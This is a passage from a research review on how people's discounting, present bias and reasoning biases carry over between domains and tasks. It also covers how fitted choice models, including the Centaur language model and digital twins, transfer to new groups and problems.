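Discount rates for the two snacks were the most highly correlated, beer came next, and money was the least like the others. The students also rated how tempting they found each reward. Those tempted by chips but not beer discounted chips more steeply than beer, and those tempted by candy but not beer discounted candy more steeply than beer. The 34 students with the opposite tastes tended to discount beer more steeply, but there were too few of them for a clear result.

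The more impatient of two people in one domain may therefore be the less impatient in another, partly because each is most impatient for the rewards they find hardest to resist. But temptation explains only a small part of the variation. The correlation between how tempting students found a reward and how steeply they discounted it was 0.19 for beer, 0.14 for chips and 0.03 for candy.

Differences between groups can also persist across several outcomes. *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* reports that smokers discounted money, food and entertainment, but not alcohol, more steeply than non-smokers did. Knowing only whether someone smoked would help an observer predict that person's discounting, but it would not identify the unusually patient smokers.

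### Money, health and a free flu shot

Health is a more demanding test than snacks, because people seldom buy it directly or choose when to receive it. Gretchen Chapman's *Temporal discounting and utility for health and money* (1996) compared hypothetical choices about future health and money in three experiments. People were fairly consistent within each domain, but their discount rates for health were only weakly related to their rates for money. Answers to different questions about money correlated at 0.82 on average, and answers to different questions about health at 0.64. Differences in how an extra dollar and an extra year of health add to a person's satisfaction could have distorted the comparison, but Chapman tested this and found that it did not account for the weak link.

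Chapman, Brewer and colleagues (2001) extended the comparison to real decisions in *Value for the Future and Preventive Health Behavior*. They surveyed 679 employees of two New Jersey universities that offered free flu shots. A flu shot means some time and a sore arm now but may prevent an illness months later, so patient people should be more willing to have one. The employees imagined that their car had been towed and chose between a $70 fine now and a different fine in four months. They also chose between a seven-day flu now and a flu of a different length in four months.

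Answers about money and health correlated at 0.24. Estimates of how much noise weakened this correlation depend on the measure of reliability. When some of the employees answered again a year later, their new answers correlated with their old ones at only 0.39 for money and 0.26 for health. Correcting for those figures raises 0.24 to about 0.75. Correcting instead for the consistency within each domain in the 1996 experiments raises it only to 0.33. The first correction is probably too large, since some people's patience may really have changed in a year. The second may be too small, because the 1996 figures come from different questions and different people.

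The employees' answers were even less informative about what they did. Impatience about the fine correlated at 0.12 with refusing the flu shot. Surprisingly, impatience about the flu had a weaker correlation of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 169 employees asked about their pensions, those who were more impatient about the fine were, if anything, more likely to make voluntary contributions. Random variation in the decisions themselves does not explain these results well, because having a flu shot one year correlated at 0.61 with having one the next. In two further studies, Chapman and colleagues found little or no relationship between discounting and whether patients took their blood pressure or cholesterol medication.

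Despite these weak links, a person's discount rate could be the same on a questionnaire and in a clinic, because whether someone gets a flu shot also depends on how likely they think they are to catch flu and how much they dislike needles. But an observer who uses a rate from one task to interpret a choice on another has to account for such factors too.

Even the direction of discounting can change. The average employee would have postponed the $70 fine only if it fell to about $60, so they wanted to get it over with. By contrast, the blood pressure patients, whose average age was 79, on average valued $200 immediately as much as $382 in six months. They were even more impatient for relief from chest pain, and regarded a drug that immediately removed 20 per cent of the pain as equal to one that removed 70 per cent but took six months to start working.

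Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked people about financial, environmental and health outcomes, some immediate and some delayed by one or ten years. In all three domains, people discounted gains more than losses. The correlations between their discount rates depended more on whether the outcomes were gains or losses than on the domain. A rate measured with cash prizes might therefore predict how someone values a future improvement in their health better than it predicts how they treat a future bill.

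People may also have a good reason to discount health and money differently, because they usually cannot exchange one for the other at a fixed price. If they could, using two rates would lead them to reverse their choices. In *Your Money or Your Health*, Chapman (2002) told some participants that health and money were tradable and told others that they were not. The two rates agreed more closely when participants thought they could trade. Some of the apparent inconsistency between domains may therefore reflect correct beliefs about whether money can buy health.

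### Present bias over money and work

Present bias is the part of discounting that researchers most often call an error. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever happens immediately, and so abandons plans that they made when all the consequences were still in the future. Economists usually represent it with a separate factor:

value now = b · δ^t · A, for any delay t above zero

An immediate outcome keeps its full value A. The factor δ discounts an outcome steadily for each day of delay, while b reduces every delayed outcome by the same proportion. A b of 1 means no present bias. (Economists usually write b as β, which is unrelated to the beta of the Boltzmann model.) Suppose b is 0.9 and someone is dividing work between next week and the week after. The factor b reduces the weight of both weeks' work equally, so it doesn't affect the plan. When next week arrives, that week's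 work counts in full while the following week's is still multiplied by 0.9, so the person postpones some of the work planned for that week.

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) measured b over work and money in the same students at the University of California, Berkeley. The work consisted of copying out blurred Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each task took about 50 seconds. In the first week, students divided up to 50 tasks between the second and third weeks. Each task they did in the second week removed between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks from the third, depending on the choice. In the second week they made the same choices again, with the work now immediately ahead of them. Everyone who finished the seven-week experiment received $100 at the end, so these choices did not affect what they earned.

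In separate choices, the students divided $20 between two visits to the laboratory and earned interest on whatever they left for the later one. They received any immediate payment in cash.

On average, the 80 students in the main analysis planned to do 26.6 tasks on the earlier date, but when it came they chose to do 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimate of b was 0.89 for work and 0.99 for money, and the researchers could not distinguish the money estimate from no bias. Among the 75 students with complete data on both, the correlation between the two estimates was −0.05, so a student's present bias about money was essentially no help in predicting their present bias about work.

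When the researchers added the choices from a second three-week round, the estimates of b were still almost uncorrelated, but students classed as present-biased about money were somewhat more likely to be classed as present-biased about work, with a correlation of 0.24.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that people can save and borrow money. A student who wants to spend $20 tonight can use a credit card and still choose the larger payment in three weeks. Choices about payments should then depend on the interest rates available to the student elsewhere, whatever their self-control. Students can't save or borrow completed rows of Tetris in this way. On this account, present bias may be equally strong when people decide what to spend and when to work, but choices between payments don't measure it. The low correlation would then reflect a flaw in the source task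 rather than a change in the bias. The correlation may also be low partly because most estimates of b for money were close to 1, which left little variation between students to correlate with the estimates for work.

Some students seemed to recognise the bias in themselves. In the fourth week, the researchers let them choose whether their advance plan or their later choice would probably take effect. When this was free, 59 per cent favoured the advance plan, and these students had put off more work in the second week than the others. That supports calling the later choice a lapse, but the students may not have considered it a serious one, because almost nobody would pay more than 25 cents to bind themselves.

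A newer experiment found a similar average but a very different correlation. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, asked people online how many typing tasks they would do on each of three consecutive days at different rates of pay. Work chosen for the same day was immediate, but all payments came on the third day, so pay was immediate only for choices made that day. The estimates of b were 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.93 to 1.09 for money, and again the researchers could not distinguish the money estimates from 1. They also cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which b averaged close to 1 for money and 0.88 for other rewards. Yet across participants, present bias over work and present bias over money correlated at about 0.75.

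The two estimates came partly from the same choices, which weakens what is, at face value, some of the best evidence that an error carries over between domains. The researchers measured bias over work by comparing how much people agreed to do immediately with how much they agreed to do later. They measured bias over money by comparing immediate work on the first two days with immediate work on the third, when pay was immediate too. Someone who chose to do little on the second day because they felt tired would look more present-biased on both measures, which would produce a positive correlation even if the two biases were unrelated. Augenblick's team avoided this problem by using separate choices for money and work, though their money choices may have revealed little about present bias.

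Cerrone and colleagues also asked participants to predict their own later choices. The biases that people predicted for themselves over work and over money correlated at only 0.37. Such predictions can affect planning, because someone who expects to put work off may take precautions that an equally biased person who doesn't expect it would not. An observer might have to learn people's awareness of a bias separately in each domain, even if the bias itself carried over.

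Present bias can also change while the outcome stays the same. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. In most experiments of this kind, researchers pick one of many choices at random and carry out only that one. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day had a 9 per cent chance of being carried out. An observer who learned a student's present bias from that experiment could therefore underestimate how much the student would put off an essay they definitely had to write.

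## Tests of many reasoning biases in the same people

Besides present bias, researchers can measure how much people let past spending sway their decisions, misjudge probabilities and overrate their own knowledge. Tests of these biases give more direct evidence of error than measures of attitudes to risk, because the experimenter knows the right answer or can show that two answers contradict each other. If people prone to one bias were prone to all of them, an observer could use any convenient test and apply the result widely. Otherwise, the observer has to measure each bias separately and then check whether it carries over from one part of life to another.

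### How a bias score works

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to persist with something because of what it has already cost. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes a common test of it. Participants imagine that they have paid $6.95 to watch a film in a hotel room and that after five minutes it seems pretty bad. They choose whether to keep watching or change the channel, then make the same choice about a film that was free. A person who would keep watching only if they had paid gets the item wrong, while someone who would make the same choice both times gets it right. The test compares the two choices because neither is a mistake by itself, as some people enjoy bad films.

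Tests of framing also use pairs of questions. Researchers might say that a treatment saves 90 patients in 100 and later that 10 in 100 die, and count a changed answer as an error. But people who notice the repetition try to be consistent, so the framing effect is weaker than when different people answer the two versions, and a good score may partly reflect memory of the first question.

Other tests have a single right answer. In one, a slot machine pays out on about one play in ten, and Lori has just won on her first three plays. Her chance of winning the next is still one in ten. People who think it is lower commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck must even out. People who think it is higher make the opposite mistake of expecting the streak to continue. One published scoring scheme gives both groups zero. Aczel and colleagues object that such a score does not validly measure the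 gambler's fallacy. It would be even less useful for correcting people's judgments, since the two groups need opposite corrections.

Aczel and colleagues also examined whether different tests of the same bias are interchangeable. They wrote two questionnaires covering 13 biases, all set in business, and gave one or the other to 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students. In a second study, 527 people took one of three questionnaires built from well-known tests of seven biases. Scores within each questionnaire were only weakly related, and the pattern of relationships differed between questionnaires meant to measure the same biases. This suggests that wording and storyline affect who makes a mistake. But each participant saw only one version, so the researchers could not check directly whether the same people erred on different versions.

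### Reliable tests that hardly agree

In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015) tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases: the sunk cost effect, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), hindsight bias (overrating how predictable an outcome was), base rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case), overconfidence, belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it happened to turn out). The experiments produced all the expected effects, but the correlations between the biases were below 0.20.

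Noise is a poor explanation for this result, because six of the seven tests had reliabilities above 0.70, far higher than is usual for behavioural measures of risk taking. Correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.20 between two such tests to 0.29 at most. The reliabilities come from agreement between questions about the same bias, so they are not evidence that the biases last. They do mean that each test measured something, most of it unrelated to the other biases. Teovanovic and colleagues found two common factors but doubted that they were robust, and concluded that a single factor of rationality was not plausible.

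Whether a study finds a general factor depends partly on which tests it uses. Psychologists who find one often use Adult Decision-Making Competence, a standard set of six tasks that covers skills such as applying decision rules and resisting the effects of framing. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, combined these with four further tests of bias. They could reasonably merge the six standard scores into one measure of competence, but two factors described all ten tasks better. They call one factor "mindware gaps", meaning that people lack rules they need, such as those of probability. They call the other "contaminated mindware", meaning that people have acquired misleading beliefs or habits of thought, which those with gaps do not necessarily have.

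Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found that a single factor best described their tests in both studies. But the factor was weak and explained only a modest part of the differences between people. It was most closely related to numeracy and to actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. The common factor may therefore be mostly skill with numbers and a habit of checking one's own thinking.

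### The case for a general factor

A shared skill could still be useful to an observer if it were strong enough. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, who developed the adult competence tasks, found in 2007 that people who did badly on them reported more bad outcomes in their lives. The link held after they accounted for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the tasks measure something that matters outside the laboratory and that intelligence tests miss.

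Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, looked for a common factor in 331 adults aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta. In one task, participants read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. In another, participants learn that a group contains 996 women and 4 men, read about a randomly chosen member who fits a male stereotype, and decide whether this person is a man or a woman. In a third, the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. People tend to overlook the card showing an odd number, which would disprove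 the rule if it had an A on the other side.

Scores on the Linda and stereotype tasks correlated at 0.49. Scores on the card task correlated at 0.29 with the Linda task and 0.19 with the stereotype task. A common factor explained 74 per cent of the variation in scores on the Linda task, 33 per cent on the stereotype task and 11 per cent on the card task. This factor correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two overlap but are not the same.

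These tests were noisier than those of Teovanovic and colleagues, with reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.69. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between the Linda and stereotype tasks to about 0.87, but raises the card task's correlations to only 0.43 and 0.34. Such corrections are rough when reliabilities are this low. The pattern still makes sense, because in both the Linda and stereotype tasks people are tempted to judge a probability by how well a description fits a stereotype. An error may carry over well between two problems when people are tempted to use the same shortcut in both.

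On a fourth task, people who did better on the other tasks gave less accurate answers, the opposite of what a general factor would predict. Participants read, for example, that 1 per cent of people have skin cancer and that a test detects it 99.5 per cent of the time but gives a false alarm for 0.5 per cent of healthy people. They then estimated the chance that someone with a positive result has cancer, which is about 67 per cent. Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of their factor because including it would have made the factor hard to interpret, and they acknowledge that the result could count against a common ability.

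One possible reason is that a person who guesses 50 per cent is off by 17 points, while one who reads the problem carefully, ignores the rarity of the disease and answers 99.5 per cent is off by more than 32. If so, the more careful people were making a more consistent mistake. An observer would be wrong to assume that they needed less correction because they were good at other problems.

### The same biases three years later

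Economists have measured biases in broader samples than psychologists usually do. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, surveyed 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017 on 17 tendencies, from ignoring compound interest to avoiding gambles with unknown odds. Eight of these can go in either direction, as when people are overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers counted 25 biases.

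The share of people showing each bias hardly changed. It averaged 43 per cent in 2014 and 42 per cent in 2017, and no bias became more or less common by over seven percentage points. Individuals changed more. On average, 73 per cent of people showed a given bias either both times or neither time, but for a bias that affects 43 per cent of people, about 51 per cent would do so by chance. Chance agreement is higher for biases that are much rarer or much more common.

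The researchers also ranked people by how strongly they showed each bias and correlated the two rankings. The table compares some of their results with other estimates they cite.

| Measure | Correlation after three years | Other estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss aversion | 0.47 | 0.40 after six months |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 0.24 | 0.21 after six months |
| Inconsistent choices, two measures | 0.20 and 0.29 | 0.24 after six months |
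| Future bias about money | 0.11 | – |
| Present bias about money | 0.04 | 0.03 after about 16 months; 0.36 after a year |
| Average of all 25 biases | 0.33 | – |
| Patience about money | 0.29 | 0.47 after six months |
| Four tests of cognitive skill | 0.48 to 0.81 | – |

Stango and Zinman attribute most of the apparent change to noise. They corrected for it with a method similar to the one Gillen and colleagues used on repeated questions. They predicted people's scores on each bias from their scores on the other biases, rather than from a second version of the same test, and kept only the predictable part. This raised the average correlation from 0.33 to about 0.80. For 14 of the 25 biases, the margin of error included perfect stability. Biases in choices about money over time were less stable than most, and errors in arithmetic and probability were more stable.

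The correction assumes that random errors on different tests are unrelated. Stango and Zinman checked this and argue that the most likely violations would make 0.80 too low. But the method also uses other biases as predictors, so it relies on what each bias shares with the rest, such as a weakness with numbers. If that shared part is more stable than the part specific to each bias, 0.80 overstates how stable the whole bias is. An observer trying to correct a particular mistake needs the specific part as well.

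Even taken at face value, the 0.80 figure measures only stability over time on the same questions. It supports measuring a bias once and using the result years later on the same kind of problem, but not on a different kind.

### Which economic biases go together

Economists' surveys find clusters of related biases more often than a single tendency to be irrational. Stango and Zinman, in *We are all behavioral, more or less*, report that biases are positively correlated within a person, especially after they correct for noise. They needed four common factors to summarise 17 biases and three standard measures of risk and time preferences.

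*The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2019) measured 11 patterns of choice in 190 people at Brown University. The detailed correlations appear in their 2015 draft, *Is it All Connected?* The strongest correlation, 0.83, was between people's valuations of two bets on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, one where they weren't told the mix of colours and one where they knew a computer had chosen the mix at random. Caution about gambles with a possible loss correlated at 0.63 with unwillingness to pay for a lottery ticket. Two forms of the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility theory, correlated at only 0.30.

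The 0.83 figure partly reflects a dislike of gambles in general, since someone who undervalues all bets will undervalue both of these. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) removed that influence by comparing each bet with an ordinary one whose odds people knew. (This is Jonathan Chapman, not the Gretchen Chapman who surveyed employees about flu shots.) In its representative sample of 1,000 American adults, the correlation between the two aversions was still substantial, at 0.47 after correction for noise. However, people who disliked unknown odds were no more cautious than others about ordinary lotteries.

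The survey covered 21 kinds of behaviour, including generosity, punishment and attitudes to risk, and six components accounted for 60 per cent of the variation. On average, people demanded 91 per cent of a lottery ticket's average payout to sell it but would pay only 65 per cent to buy it. Across people, the two prices correlated at −0.11, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A person's caution as a buyer was therefore almost no help in predicting their caution as a seller, even for the same ticket in the same survey. At Brown, the corresponding correlation was 0.33, so the result may depend on who takes part or on how researchers ask the questions.

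Which measures of caution correlate seems to depend on how the questions are set up. Selling prices correlated with other measures in which the lottery stayed fixed and the sum of money varied. Buying prices correlated with measures in which a sum of money or a lottery stayed fixed while the prize in another lottery varied. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues suggest that people treat the fixed item as a reference point and judge the alternative against it. If so, an observer who used a measure of someone's caution to predict their other choices would need to know what that person was treating as the reference point.

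Overconfidence is a better example of carry-over. The survey measured whether people overestimated their own scores, overrated their performance relative to others, and placed too much trust in the accuracy of their guesses. All three fell into one component, although it split into two when the researchers allowed more components. But these errors can run in opposite directions, even on a single test. On average, Dean and Ortoleva's participants underestimated their own scores on 17 puzzles by 0.8 but expected to beat the group's average by 0.9. Correcting their score forecasts for general overconfidence would have lowered estimates that were already too low.

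### How often people err, and in which direction

To correct a person's choices, an observer needs to know how often the person makes mistakes and in which direction. The frequency of mistakes seems more likely to carry over between domains than their direction. Erceg's and Burgoyne's teams found common factors in tests of how often people gave the right answer. Teovanovic and colleagues measured how strongly particular irrelevant facts influenced people, and found that these effects had little in common. The tests also differed in content, so this contrast is only suggestive.

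Cognitive ability is a plausible reason why people who often make errors on one kind of problem also do so on others. People who can follow a calculation, or hold back the first answer that comes to mind, should make fewer mistakes on many kinds of problem. In Burgoyne's study, the common factor correlated at 0.49 with attention control, the ability to override automatic responses. However, ability need not lead people to any particular choice.

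Studies of attitudes to risk test this idea. Some had found that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk-averse, and others had found the reverse. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.02. They argue that the earlier results conflicted because researchers had mistaken errors for preferences. Careless choices can look cautious or bold depending on the options, as with the lottery pairs of Olschewski and colleagues.

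In one price list they describe, people choose between a sure payment, which rises from $0 to $190 in steps of $10 over 20 rows, and a gamble with equal chances of $300 and nothing. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the gamble until the sure payment reaches $150. Someone who chooses at random takes it in about 10 rows, the same number as a cautious person who values the gamble at between $90 and $100. The random chooser therefore looks risk-averse. If most of the sure payments were above $150, taking the gamble half the time would look like risk seeking.

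Random choice looked like risk aversion in 58 per cent of the cases that Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues collected, like risk seeking in 23 per cent, and like neither in most of the rest. If less able people choose at random more often, they should appear more risk-averse than others on lists that favour the gamble and more risk-seeking on lists that favour the sure payment. The correlation between ability and risk aversion should then be negative on the first kind of list and positive on the second. It averaged −0.10 on the first and 0.01 on the second, so the averages support the first prediction better than the second.

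An experiment by Andersson and colleagues, which the meta-analysis cites, tested this directly by giving people both kinds of list. Participants with lower ability chose at random more often, and their apparent attitude to risk depended on the list's design. In another data set, from 672 students in Zurich, about 6 per cent switched back and forth between the gamble and the sure payment as they went down a list, which suggests that they misunderstood it. Students who solved more reasoning puzzles switched back and forth less, with a correlation of −0.21. However, an earlier meta-analysis, which included tasks where people learn the odds from experience, found a small link between ability and risk taking for gains, so not all the evidence suggests that ability has no effect on risk attitudes.

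This kind of mistake can also arise when one person is observed twice. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues warn that anything that reduces attention or motivation may look like a change in preferences. If someone chooses carefully on the source task but is distracted on the target task, an observer who assumes the same amount of noise on both will infer that the person's attitude to risk has changed.

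Suppose an observer finds that a shop manager gets four in ten probability questions wrong. The observer then has reason to trust each of the manager's choices less, and so to assume a lower beta. But the observer still would not know whether the manager keeps unprofitable shops open too long because of the money already spent on them, or closes shops too soon after a run of bad weeks. As with the student's late starts, lowering beta does not correct an inference that is biased in one direction.

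Ability is a weak predictor even of how often people make errors. In the three-year survey, cognitive skills, personality, patience, risk aversion and demographics together explained an average of only 6 per cent of the variation in each bias, after adjustment for the number of predictors. These general measures therefore do not account for most of what makes one person more biased than another on a given test.

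An observer might do better to learn the direction of each bias from the population, since the share of people showing each bias barely changed over three years. In Jonathan Chapman's survey, 74 per cent of people demanded more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy one. A standard correction for that gap would move most people's prices in the right direction. But it would distort the prices of the remaining quarter, and scores on other biases would be little help in identifying those people.

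## Choice models carried from one group or task to another

A bias score measures one tendency, but a person's choice usually depends on several at once. Economists and psychologists therefore also fit models that predict people's choices from a description of the options. Because a fitted model includes people's errors as well as their preferences, it should predict badly for new people or new problems if the errors change.

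Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data from 14 earlier papers on people's certainty equivalents for lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person considers exactly as good as a lottery. If $4 is the smallest sure sum someone would accept in place of a coin toss for $10 or nothing, their certainty equivalent is $4. The papers covered 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from a single study run in 30 countries. Andrews and colleagues treated each group, together with the lotteries it saw, as a domain, so every domain involves money.

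### How to measure transfer error

Transfer error is the error that a model fitted to one domain makes in another. Andrews and colleagues calculated it in dollars:

transfer error = √( Σ (f(x) − y)² / m )

Here x describes a lottery in the target domain, y is the certainty equivalent a participant gave for it, and m is the number of answers. The prediction f(x) comes from a model fitted only to the other domain.

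They fitted each model to each of the 44 domains and tested it on the other 43, which gave 1,892 transfer errors per model. Their forecast interval for a new domain runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors. Adding the new domain would raise the number of pairs of training and test domains to 1,980, of which the observed pairs make up 43/45. An interval that contains 90 per cent of the observed errors will therefore contain the error in the new domain with a probability of at least 0.90 × 43/45, or 86 per cent.

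This guarantee assumes that all the domains, including the new one, are random draws from the same source. They may differ in any way, as long as nobody could predict how the new one will differ. The assumption fails if behaviour drifts over time, or if experimenters work only in convenient places and then apply the model elsewhere. It would also fail if someone fitted a model to money lotteries and used it on medical decisions, so the 86 per cent figure does not cover that kind of transfer.

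### Economic models against flexible algorithms

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two general-purpose machine-learning algorithms. The first economic model, expected utility theory, had one adjustable number, for risk aversion. The second, cumulative prospect theory, describes common departures from expected utility and had up to four. Two of them control how the value of gains and losses grows with their size, and the other two, δ and γ, control how people weight probabilities:

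w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ and γ are both 1, the weight w(p) equals the true probability p. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, people treat a 1 per cent chance as about 9 per cent and a 99 per cent chance as about 91 per cent.

The algorithms had no built-in theory of risk. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression relies mostly on the training lotteries that most resemble the new one. When the researchers trained the models on some answers from a domain and tested them on others from the same domain, both algorithms beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 domains. The advantage was small, as the average error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility. However, the economic models were more reliable across domains.

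| Model | Forecast interval for transfer error ($) | Error as a multiple of the best error in the target domain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory, four numbers | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The intervals start at almost the same point, but the algorithms' upper limits are about twice as high. The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, but its error was sometimes far larger, up to 33 times that of prospect theory.

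The 30 country samples resemble one another, so the researchers also repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain, and the algorithms again transferred worse. Training on three domains instead of one narrowed the gap. In the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics*, Wu (2026), one of the researchers, calls the results "suggestive evidence", which seems right because the intervals overlap so much.

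### New people or new lotteries

The algorithms could cope with new people but not with new lotteries, which suggests that their poor transfer did not come from learning quirks of one group. In the 30-country study, nearly all the groups saw the same 28 lotteries, and Andrews and colleagues found that the algorithms transferred between countries about as well as the economic models. The forecast intervals for all the models stayed within about 25 per cent of the best error in the target country. When the researchers regrouped the same answers by lottery, so that a model fitted to one lottery had to predict the answers to another, the economic models outperformed the algorithms by an even wider margin than in the main analysis.

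Suppose a model has learned only that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and must now predict how they value a lottery that pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise. People value this second lottery at $11. A decision tree trained on only the first answer predicts $3 again. An expected utility model estimates risk aversion from that answer, applies the same formula to the new prizes and predicts just under $11.

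The lotteries alone, without people's answers, also gave a good indication of when the random forest would do worse than prospect theory. When every lottery in the training domain had the same two prizes, the random forest's predicted error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. This problem did not arise for the planner that Shah and colleagues trained on grids, because the same generator produced its source and target tasks.

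These results support using a common formula for how people treat risk, at least within money lotteries. They do not test whether an individual's errors are stable, because each fitted model makes a single prediction per lottery for the whole group. Differences between participants therefore count as error that no such model could remove.

### More lotteries, but noisier choices

More examples may be enough to fix an algorithm that extrapolates badly. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced the data set now called choices13k, which contains more than 240,000 human judgments on 13,000 choices between gambles. Peterson and colleagues trained a series of neural networks on these data in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They first required the networks to follow established theories, then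 removed the restrictions step by step, and the least restricted network predicted best. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the resulting theory as a mixture of earlier ones, in which people's strategy depends on details of each gamble, such as its largest and smallest outcomes.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, asked whether such networks also predict choices made in a laboratory. The online data came from 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned 75 cents plus a bonus. The laboratory data came from 446 participants at two Israeli universities, who each made 750 choices and earned an average of about 45 shekels. The laboratory data covered only 150 problems, too few to train a network from scratch, so the researchers first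 trained the network for those data on artificial choices from a psychological model.

The table shows the typical error in predicting what percentage of choices went to one of the two gambles. It is calculated from the mean squared errors that Thomas and colleagues report for problems not used in training.

| Network | Error on laboratory choices (points) | Error on online choices (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
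| Trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Trained on online choices | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Peterson and colleagues' least restricted design, trained online | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with noise added to match the online data | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Each network did best on the kind of data it was trained on. The networks trained on online data had thousands of gambles to learn from and predicted new online problems well, so a shortage of examples does not explain why they did worse on the laboratory data. Results were similar on a larger laboratory set, which contains 694,500 choices by 926 people according to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019).

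The laboratory and online groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $96 with a 90 per cent chance, $14 with a 5 per cent chance and $12 with a 5 per cent chance. Gamble B pays $96 with an 85 per cent chance, $90 with a 5 per cent chance and $12 with a 10 per cent chance. A "dominates" B because, for any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. On most problems of this kind, the laboratory group chose the better gamble 84 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 97 per cent for the online group.

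Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were choosing more carelessly. They kept the laboratory network but assumed that about 28 per cent of online workers guessed and that the rest chose as the students did, but with more noise. To add this noise, they multiplied the log-odds of each choice by 0.62, which is equivalent to reducing beta by 38 per cent in the Boltzmann model. If 95 per cent of students would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that about 76 per cent of online workers will. This adjustment closed more than half the gap between the laboratory and online networks on the online data.

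It also made predictions for the laboratory much worse, as the table shows, so neither group's level of noise fit the other group's choices. Carelessness may not be the only cause, since the online workers also had fewer rounds of practice with feedback on each problem. The laboratory is not necessarily the better guide to how people normally choose. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions, and that online workers did better on one test of attention.

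### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A network trained on gambles can predict only gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model meant to cover many kinds of task. Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, on written records of psychology experiments. The records contain over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Centaur reads the instructions and the choices made so far, then predicts the next choice.

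Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. They also reported that it generalised to new cover stories, changed task structures and entirely new domains. These tests cover a wider range of tasks than the lottery studies, and the results suggest that people's choices in different experiments have a good deal in common.

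Critics mostly dispute what the predictions mean. In the "two-step" task, a first choice affects which options a person gets next. Some people use these links to plan, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, which is a worse strategy. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur's simulated choices reproduce the human mix of planners, repeaters and people in between, but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning. Reproducing the mix also doesn't show which people are repeaters, or whether they would make a similar mistake on another task.

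*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that models of this kind are domain-general. The lack of a mechanism doesn't prevent prediction, but it matters to an observer who wants to infer preferences. Centaur predicts a choice directly from a description of the task, with no separate reward function that an observer could read off or change. As Christiano argued about perfect predictors, a model can reproduce a mistake without identifying it as one.

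### Digital twins of individual people

To predict an individual's errors, researchers have also built "digital twins", language models that use a person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans for nearly two and a half hours each. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and demographics, then had it predict the person's answers in 16 experiments on reasoning biases and in a set of buying decisions. This directly tested whether people's errors can be predicted from other facts about them.

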